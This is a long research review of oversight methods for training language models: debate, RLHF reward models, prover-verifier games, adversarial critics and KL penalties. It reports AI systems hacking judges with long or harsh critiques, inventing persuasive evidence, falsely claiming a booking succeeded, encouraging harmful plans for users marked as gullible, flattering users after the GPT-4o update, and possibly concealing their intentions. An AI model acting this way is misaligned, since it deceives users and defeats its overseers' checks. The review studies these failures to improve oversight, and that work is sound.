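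In another set of runs, the researchers prompted Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. In some of these runs, they also prompted Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, whether Alice's answer was right or wrong. Accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but recovered during training to a similar peak, and Alice ended up simply solving the problems. Early on, she sometimes revealed in her visible answer that she was supposed to get it wrong.

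Debate was again more robust than the baseline. When both players had dishonest prompts and the judge was weakened, Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him, but Alice improved about as much as she did when Bob had the normal prompt.

This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues say. A prompt only sets where training starts, and solving the problem is an easier way to win the judge's approval than hiding a mistake from an opponent. A model with a dishonest habit from earlier training might keep it. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. Their proposal depends on starting with models that are not yet so misaligned and rewarding them during training for exposing each other.

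### Alternatives to a learning opponent

Two simpler changes did not work as well as debate. In the first, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one. The hope was that a correct solution would make a wrong one look worse, but the policy hacked this judge faster than the baseline judge, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the second, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with her reasoning.

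In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. Allowing draws didn't help either. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training Bob alongside Alice is essential.

This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments, where ordinary critiques raised accuracy on most tasks and choosing the most damaging ones added little. Two differences could explain this. Alice can adapt only in reinforcement learning, where she can learn over thousands of solutions what a fixed critic tends to overlook and exploit it. Arcadia's ordinary critic also benefited from averaging over 50 critiques. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the runs with frozen critics were only preliminary.

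To find out why Bob stopped improving so early, the researchers froze Alice and trained him with the answer key in two ways. When his reward depended on saying correctly whether a solution was right, he learned to do so reasonably well. When it depended on convincing the judge of the truth, whether by supporting Alice or refuting her, he improved only slowly. Bob can therefore learn to recognize mistakes that he still can't convince the judge of. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict. In either case, improving Bob would help little unless the judge also improved.

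The judge's task is also harder because it rules only on the final answer, and a flawed argument can end in a correct number. When Bob finds a real error, the judge may still have to work out the answer itself to know whether the error mattered, whereas in theory checking one small step would be enough.

### The critic's exploits and the word limit

The most important qualification to the result is that Bob's critiques had a word limit. In preliminary runs without it, his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour long answers, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues write that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the designers restrict the players.

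The collapse likely happened because Bob was persuading the judge to reject right and wrong answers alike. If he wins nearly every debate, Alice gets almost no reward for any answer, so the reward no longer favours correct ones. Training also keeps changing the weights they share, so Alice can get worse rather than just fail to improve.

The researchers reply that they aren't trying to make Bob honest. After training, they keep only Alice's first response and discard the rest, including Bob. Their post compares him to a highly motivated lawyer who argues his side whether or not it deserves to win. Even if Bob lies, the protocol has worked if Alice's answers are correct. His advantage from speaking second also helps, because it forces Alice to write solutions that can survive a determined attack.

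This is a good argument as long as the attacks work better on wrong answers than on right ones. They did in the runs with a word limit, since the judge's verdicts stayed linked to the truth and accuracy held. They evidently didn't in the runs without a limit, but the researchers could tell only because they had an answer key. A developer using debate for summaries or research plans would have to choose the word limit without an answer key. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results, which is reassuring, but at 150 Bob was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

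Kenton and colleagues admit that Bob fell short of the ideal lawyer. He pointed out real mistakes, but he also insisted in capital letters that Alice's errors were catastrophic. The researchers say this behaviour doesn't inspire confidence, and that limiting Bob to prevent it may also keep him from raising a substantive objection. Some errors, such as the missing roots, are easy to show in a hundred words, but a subtle flaw in a long proof or a large software change may need a page. The word cap therefore does the most harm on the tasks that are hardest to judge, which are the ones debate is meant for.

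The length cap applies only to what Bob shows the judge, so his private reasoning can be any length. He can search thoroughly for a flaw but still has to explain it within the cap. Debate training also takes more steps than the baseline and makes the software more complicated. Giving the two players separate weights would prevent learning one role from interfering with the other, but it would double the memory needed.

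### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

At about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar set-up and got an apparently different result, which Kenton and colleagues summarize as rising accuracy together with worsening judge hacking. The table compares the two experiments.

| | Gemini experiment (Kenton) | Qwen experiment (Wells) |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters |
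| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Similar to a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad | The harder levels of MATH, an older set of competition problems |
| Limit on length | Critiques of up to 150 words, private reasoning unrestricted | 768 tokens for each text, private reasoning included |
| Judge during training | Verdicts stay linked to the truth | Rejects more and more correct answers |
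| Policy accuracy | Rises, then holds | Rises |

In the Qwen experiment, debate with the weaker judge gave higher accuracy than training without an opponent, but lower than training on the answer key. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

Kenton and colleagues put much of the difference down to this kind of *saturation*, where a model already does a task so well that training has little room to improve it. The Qwen policy had nearly mastered its problems before training began, which they think is why the researchers had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the Gemini experiment, both solving problems and criticizing solutions left room for improvement, so nobody had to weaken the policy. That experiment also updated all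 the model's parameters.

The Qwen critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first told the judge that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge's verdicts no longer reliably reflected whether solutions were correct, mostly because it was rejecting correct ones. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

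Accuracy could rise anyway because the training algorithm compares each solution only with other solutions to the same problem. A judge that accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones rejects most right answers, but they still get a higher average reward than wrong ones. The policy can keep improving until the two rates meet. In single-player training, hacking instead makes the judge accept more and more wrong answers. Both kinds of hacking shrink the difference between $t$ and $f$, and the Gemini runs without a word limit show that the critic's kind can also ruin a policy.

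The evidence from the Qwen experiment is preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers say they put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. The policy's accuracy might also have fallen in a longer run. Still, the critics in the two projects developed much the same habits with different models, judges and problems, so one unlucky choice of model or prompt is unlikely to have caused them.

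In both projects, the critic was rewarded only for getting a solution rejected. The Qwen critic also always spoke last, as Bob did except in the runs with a rebuttal. The Qwen researchers propose penalizing a critic heavily if its opponent can show that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Kenton and colleagues suggest trying other protocols or adding rules to the judge's prompt. With a penalty, someone would have to decide which criticisms are baseless, and if the same judge decides, the critic has a reason to fool it about that too.

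## Human raters and deployed models

People take minutes to check an answer that a policy writes in seconds, so developers rarely use human ratings directly as the reward. Instead, RLHF trains the policy against a reward model that has learned from a sample of human ratings. Training teaches the policy to mislead people only if the tricks that work on the reward model also work on people.

### Training against a stand-in for human raters

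Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect on two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote Python programs to solve coding exercises from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, about 34 on average.

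The researchers built the reward signals to resemble human judgement. For the story questions, they trained one reward model on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, a pilot study showed that people usually write two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

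Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 freelancers who judged the story questions had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten students who judged the programs could run them and had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Stories, reward from Khan's verdicts | Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
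|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Human error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Policy accuracy barely changed. With the reward from Khan's verdicts, evaluators ended up choosing the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

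For the Chatbot Arena reward, the figures also show where the extra approval went. Let $e$ be the evaluators' error rate, with $p$ for the acceptance rate and $a$ for policy accuracy as before. Adding $p$ and $e$ counts every wrongly accepted answer twice and every right answer once, so the share of all answers that people wrongly accept is

$$\frac{p + e - a}{2}.$$

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that approval rose by 9.4 points and the error rate by 7.4, while accuracy fell by 1.8. The share of wrongly accepted answers therefore rose by 9.3 points, which is nearly all of the increase in approval.

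The evaluators' comments suggest how training made the policies' wrong answers more convincing. The policy that answered questions about stories had invented evidence before training too, but that evidence was often irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was plausible and the arguments were consistent. The programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied on testing them. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed all of the evaluator's tests.

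When a control run rewarded the policies for true correctness, their accuracy rose and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

### A dispute about the stories

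This experiment is often cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 blog post for the ICLR machine learning conference. They reran the experiment, intending to build on it, and noticed that the trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

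They traced this to the training code, which cut each story to roughly its first 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened ones. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, and none of the story.

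A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would have been right about 57% of the time. This policy started at about 52%, so it could improve only slightly by answering more questions correctly, but much more by becoming more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, switched to a newer model that could read that much, and had it reason before answering. Training against the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they put the shortened stories back and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. They count only that pattern as reward hacking, so Zhou's runs, where the judge's approval rose and accuracy stayed flat, wouldn't qualify.

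A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They say truncation is common in popular training software and that companies without a leading laboratory's computing power may still depend on it. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long document either.

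The reply that real overseers often can't check everything justifies withholding the story from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the policy, because a policy that can't read the story has no honest way to earn more reward. The experiment therefore shows what RLHF does when persuasion is nearly the only way to earn more reward, but it provides little evidence about how often that happens in a competent training run. The human result is still informative because the evaluators had the full story, yet the policy fooled them more often than before with arguments it had developed against a reward model that didn't have the story.

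The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun the programming task, the story task with Khan's verdicts or any of the human evaluations. They also don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

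### Ratings that come too early

People can also approve a bad answer because its consequences haven't arrived yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant that knows the features of three products. The customer sees only what the assistant says, chooses a product or none, and rates the service. If the product meets the customer's requirement, the true utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1.

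A larger language model played the customers. During training on their immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. One trained assistant told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when none did. In a comparison run, the simulated customers learned how the purchase turned out before rating it, and satisfaction and utility rose together. The runs differed mainly in when customers gave their ratings, so this comparison isolates the cause better than most in this field.

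Liang and colleagues also had real people use the assistants after training. Participants rated the assistant trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation and 2.65 once they knew the outcome, and their average utility was −0.16. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, these people judged the finished model and had no part in training it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often a model made unfounded positive claims before and after such training. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model did not know the truth, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it knew the truth was unfavourable.

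### Users who reward bad advice

A model usually has little information about paid raters, but users tell it about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in repeated rounds of conversation and training. The main starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all scenarios.

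Within a few rounds it no longer did. In one scenario, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users in therapy-like conversations wanted encouragement for harmful plans such as drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to give it.

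Users probably wouldn't all reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did. When only 2% of users did, the chatbot still encouraged those users and gave the others sensible advice. It told them apart by the background information in each conversation, which described some users as gullible or dependent and others as independent. The targeting still appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

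One-off tests mostly failed to detect the change. Chatbots trained on ratings from users who all rewarded bad behaviour often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users had scores indistinguishable from the original's. Those tests contain few conversations with the users the model had learned to treat differently. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores.

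Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of making one, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

The simulation can't show how many real people rate conversations this way, because the researchers set that in their prompts. They admit that one of their scenarios, in which users who follow harmful advice go on to have a good experience, is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough, which answers doubts about the typical user but doesn't settle whether the ratings of 2% of users would stand out when real ratings are noisy and a developer combines them with several other rewards. Testing that on real people would be expensive and, for conversations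 about drug use, hard to justify.

Targeting also requires the model to identify the type of user it is talking to. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduced targeting in a different training set-up and compared it with training in which the user's type was hidden. With the type hidden, the model learned to endorse all users' conduct more readily. It could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't, but its threshold for taking someone's side was lower. A developer would find this easier to detect than targeting because it shows up in conversations with ordinary users.

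### Whether the habit spreads

Training a model on flawed approval can change its behaviour outside the task. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour carried over to related scenarios and often to quite different ones. Liang and colleagues trained their assistant only on shopping conversations, yet it did worse than the original model on public tests covering truthfulness, invented facts, sycophancy and privacy.

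Wang, Tian and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that a model which learns to exploit small flaws in its reward may come to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. They say this can lead it to conceal its intentions and pretend to share its developers' aims, and that such behaviour can survive later safety training. The survey interprets other people's results through its own hypothesis, and the loss of truthfulness after training on shopping ratings is much milder than strategic deception. But if the stronger claim holds, checking a policy only on the task it was trained on would miss the most serious damage.

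### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

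The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before the release, results on the fixed test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with the rest, those given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

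The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward came from. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on those ratings. Kenton and colleagues could tell that their baseline failed because they had an answer key that the judge never used. The closest thing OpenAI had was its testers' unease, which was not quantified.

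The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

The OpenAI update is a documented case of one-off checks passing a model that training for approval had made worse. The evidence is the company's own account of its mistake, which it calls an early assessment. The episode is more realistic than any of the experiments but much less controlled, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the user ratings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

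*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that fits OpenAI's description. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, a reward based on their preferences favours agreement, and optimizing for that reward makes the model agree with people more. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because even one that predicted people's preferences perfectly would favour agreement.

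### Other products trained on users' reactions

Other developers have also used reactions from live users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users would give a reply a "love" reaction. Over ten past model updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of such reactions in the live product. The model therefore predicted approval very well, but this result doesn't measure whether the replies were good. The researchers warn that the reward model mostly captures positive tone, and they advise using it alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), the method brought a gain in live use but also pressure towards reward hacking.

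*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight reached the public, and seven of those increased user engagement in week-long A/B tests, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. Meta was more cautious with user reactions than OpenAI had been. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies under controlled conditions. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select examples for fine-tuning, because the raw signals were noisy and prone to reward hacking and sycophancy when used directly as a reward.

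They also kept a second preference model out of the reinforcement learning and used it to help evaluate the results. It could catch tricks that worked only on the model supplying the reward, but both models had learned from the same kind of human comparisons and may share weaknesses. If a product's stated goal is engagement, an A/B test of engagement measures that goal directly, but it doesn't measure whether the extra conversation did Meta's users any good.

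## Updating the overseer or limiting the pressure

Wang, and Kenton and colleagues, trained policies against fixed judges and continued after some of those judges had become unreliable. A developer could instead retrain the overseer as the policy changes, or limit how far training changes the policy.

### Judges trained on older models

Developers train a judge on answers from the models available at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges evaluate answers from newer models. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions from many subjects, all with known answers. On the mathematics problems, four mostly older models were each right 17% to 26% of the time, and five mostly newer models were each right 42% to 50% of the time. The researchers trained some judges on answers from the older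 group and others on answers from the newer group. Each example paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one.

The table gives results on the mathematics problems, as ranges over three base models and three training methods.

| Change | Effect on judge accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| A judge trained on older answers moves from older to newer ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
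| The developer retrains on newer answers, and the judge rates newer ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| The developer retrains on newer answers, and the judge rates older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| The questions are new to the judge | −10.2 to +0.6 |

Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did better on newer answers than on older ones, so familiarity with the answers matters, even if newer models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers recovered much of the benefit. With the one training method the researchers tried, a judge trained from scratch on newer answers beat the updated one by at most 3.3 points.

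These losses are modest, but nobody had trained the newer models against these judges. A policy that learns from a judge's approval moves towards answers the judge wrongly approves, so the judge probably becomes unreliable on the policy's answers faster than on a new model's. The fresh labels also came from an answer key. A developer overseeing work that nobody can check would have to get labels from the same people whose judgement is in doubt.

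### Prover-verifier games

Retraining can do more than keep a judge up to date if the new examples include answers written to fool it. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed training on such answers in 2021, as a game between a *prover*, which argues for an answer, and a *verifier*, which decides whether to accept it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

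Kirchner and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model only for right answers to grade-school mathematics problems, it got better at them, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The researchers therefore wanted solutions that were *legible*, meaning easy to check, and hoped that writing for a small verifier would make solutions easier for people to check as well.

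One model plays two provers, with a different prompt for each. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. In the main experiment, the verifier is a model trained with about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover.

1. The researchers split problems with known answers into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover.
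2. The untrained prover solves the verifier's problems, and the verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The researchers freeze the verifier and train the prover with reinforcement learning, assigning it one of the two roles at random each time.
4. They add the new provers' solutions to the verifier's examples, including the wrong ones that have become convincing.
5. They reset both models to their original weights and start the next round. Only the mixture of examples carries over.

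The reward combines the verifier's score with the answer key. Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score of the batch. Then

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

A solution fits the helpful role if it is right and the sneaky role if it is wrong. The last line penalizes any unconvincing solution, even one that fits its role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put fitting the role first, but it worked worse. The two provers drifted into different styles, so the verifier could probably tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

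Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Attackers trained separately, with no helpful role, also found this harder. A verifier a hundredth of the prover's size resisted every such attack after the first round, for as long as the researchers ran them. Verifiers ten times smaller resisted them only in later rounds.

The mistakes that still got through became subtler. A wrong solution from an early round digressed into speculation about a lemonade seller's relatives. A later one calculated the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet per gallon. It gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it counted four gallons instead of three, but the other steps were correct. In a pilot study, people also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design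 flaws.

The helpful prover became more accurate each round, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were right. But it was still less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, with about 60% of its solutions correct compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

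The verifier had to be the right size. One that was ten thousand times smaller than the prover made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but poorly chosen training settings might also explain the result.

The prover's reward included the answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that a verifier's approval can replace the key. In a variant closer to that question, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. They then retrained the verifier on solutions from the whole run, labelled with the key, and started again. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and with larger verifiers it reached a higher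 peak first. But the retrained verifiers resisted other kinds of attack only some of the time, and people didn't find the solutions easier to judge. Retraining therefore delayed the collapse, in a test that used school mathematics and almost perfect labels.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the legibility tax by using one text as both the model's working and its explanation. Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by separating the two roles. They trained a *solver* for correctness and then froze it. A *translator* model then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and it loses reward if it changes the final answer. As in the original game, a sneaky translator writes up wrong answers.

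The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems and the translator on 56.9%, while a prover trained in roughly the original way was right on only 22.3%. The translator avoids the loss in accuracy because it keeps the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. But when the solver is wrong, the translator has to present a wrong answer. Kim and Lee therefore use the answer key to penalize the translator for writing up a wrong answer convincingly, so that ideally a reader can see the mistake.

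They tested only two rounds with small models and no human readers. They also acknowledge that the older method may have done badly because its prover couldn't reason before writing. Their approach makes existing answers easier to check, but the verifier doesn't help make them correct. On tasks with no answer key, the solver would still need another source of reward.

### A critic whose accusations need proof

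The critics in debate training earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the criticism was true. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a critic only for faults that an outside check confirms.

The method suits tasks with many requirements, such as a biography in which every fact should be true or a program that should handle every input. Checking all of them takes a lot of work or is impossible, so the critic chooses which one to check.

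1. The *generator* writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The critic reads each answer and names a requirement that it probably fails, such as a doubtful date or an input that might break the program.
3. A *validator* outside both models settles the point. For a biography, it checks whether the claim appears in the text and agrees with Wikipedia.
4. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.
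5. Both models learn from the results.

An answer is correct only if it meets every requirement, which is the same as passing on the requirement where it does worst. Write $R(s,a,c)$ for the validator's verdict on whether answer $a$ to prompt $s$ meets requirement $c$. The training goal is then

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)].$$

A perfect critic would always find the worst requirement, so one check would do the work of all of them.

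Wu and colleagues trained models to write eight-sentence biographies and tested them on 50 people who weren't in the training data. The results below are for a generator with 8 billion parameters.

| Training method | True facts per biography | False facts | Share true | Validator checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
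| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic chooses what to check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic matched exhaustive checking with about a sixth of the checks. The gains in programming were smaller. Averaged over several benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.2 with RLAC, 52.3 when the reward came from running test cases and 50.8 before training. With a second starting model, the three scores were 56.6, 55.9 and 55.1. RLAC used 2,000 training problems, compared with about 22,000 for the test-case method. But its lead over that method was less than a point with both models, and could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated.

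These results depend on the outside check. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of true facts fell slightly below the untrained model's, from 61.9% to 60.7% for a 4-billion-parameter generator. In the earlier notation, a reliable validator makes $t = 1$, because a faultless answer always passes, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the chance that the critic overlooks a fault. A weak critic therefore makes the reward less informative but can't turn it against right answers, unlike the critic in Kenton and colleagues' runs, which did so when it had no word limit.

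The critic has to keep learning as well. With a frozen critic, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while with a learning critic it stayed above 39%. In the biography task, the 4-billion-parameter generator got past the frozen critic by making fewer claims, with 17.8 true and 3.8 false, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 under the learning critic. Judged only by the share of claims that were true, the frozen critic would look slightly better.

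Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories and scientific writing. A validator for a story would have to be a person or another AI judge, and the generator and critic could both learn to fool it. It would at least have a narrower question to answer than whether the whole story is good.

Agarwal and colleagues showed that fixed rewards may leave a solver and an auditor adapting to each other without settling, so they change the rewards during training. A program picks a reward scheme, trains both models under it, freezes them and scores their joint behaviour, then uses the score to choose the next scheme. In a toy version, the score is 1 for a right answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for an error it catches and −1 for an error it misses. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Agarwal and colleagues report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming problems than with their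 best baselines. Without an auditor, the solver learned to decline almost every problem. But to score a missed error differently from a right answer, the program again needs an independent measure of correctness.

### When the policy and the overseer adapt to each other

Retraining an overseer may not improve it. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots. The evaluator stops penalizing a trick because its training examples are now full of it, and the policy keeps using the trick because it still earns a reward. The evaluator's score then looks stable, although neither model is getting closer to what the developer wants. The risk is highest when a model produces its own reward. Wang and colleagues cite work in which self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator without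 human preference data from outside the loop.

Labels from outside prevent this only if they are correct. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people ended up accepting most of the policy's wrong answers about the stories. If a developer had then retrained the reward model on new labels from those people, it would have learned to rate those wrong answers as good, becoming less accurate even as it agreed more with its raters.

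All the experiments with updated overseers, including those with image judges that learned during the game, avoid this problem by using a key or a validator.

Kenton and colleagues argue that debate scales better than updating a reward model. Every update needs labels for the policy's latest answers, and these get harder to obtain as the tasks become too difficult for the labellers. A debating opponent learns from the judge's verdicts, so it can adapt to a new trick without further labels. The argument is plausible, but they compared debate to a frozen judge, not to one that a developer regularly retrains. They also needed labels for debate, since only the answer key showed that their word limit worked.

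A developer could combine the two by using debate for most of the training and using scarce expert labels to update the judge, particularly on debates in which a critic won with a false accusation.

### Penalties for drifting

The usual way to limit the pressure is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The policy maximizes the overseer's reward minus a multiple $\beta$ of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For a fixed reward $r(y)$, the best possible policy under this penalty is

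$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting policy's probability of giving answer $y$. If the judge gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, training makes every accepted answer $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely, relative to the rejected ones.

That limits how common a rare exploit can become. Lyu and colleagues' starting policy gave degenerate answers, such as a lone brace, about once in 9,200 tries. Suppose a judge accepts these on some hard question and rejects everything else. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 7.4, and degenerate answers make up only 0.08% of all answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and they make up about 70%. A penalty therefore protects the policy only if it is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how rare the exploit is, which the developer doesn't know.

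A penalty does nothing about common mistakes. It treats accepted right answers and accepted wrong ones alike, so the ratio between them on any one question stays the same. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The policy's accuracy can rise to 93% on a question that the starting policy gets right 60% of the time, but only to 32% on one it gets right 5% of the time, however weak the penalty. The same judge is therefore much less useful on hard questions. Real training can do better or worse than these figures, because it may never reach the best policy and because what the policy learns on one question affects the others.

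The divergence also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can become more flattering with very little increase in KL, and that policies overoptimize their rewards even under strict limits. Useful learning can require a larger increase. In the biography experiment, the divergence rose under both RLAC and the fixed reward model, but only RLAC brought a matching improvement in accuracy. A tight limit would have held back the RLAC run too, and may have held back Guan and Hou's prover.

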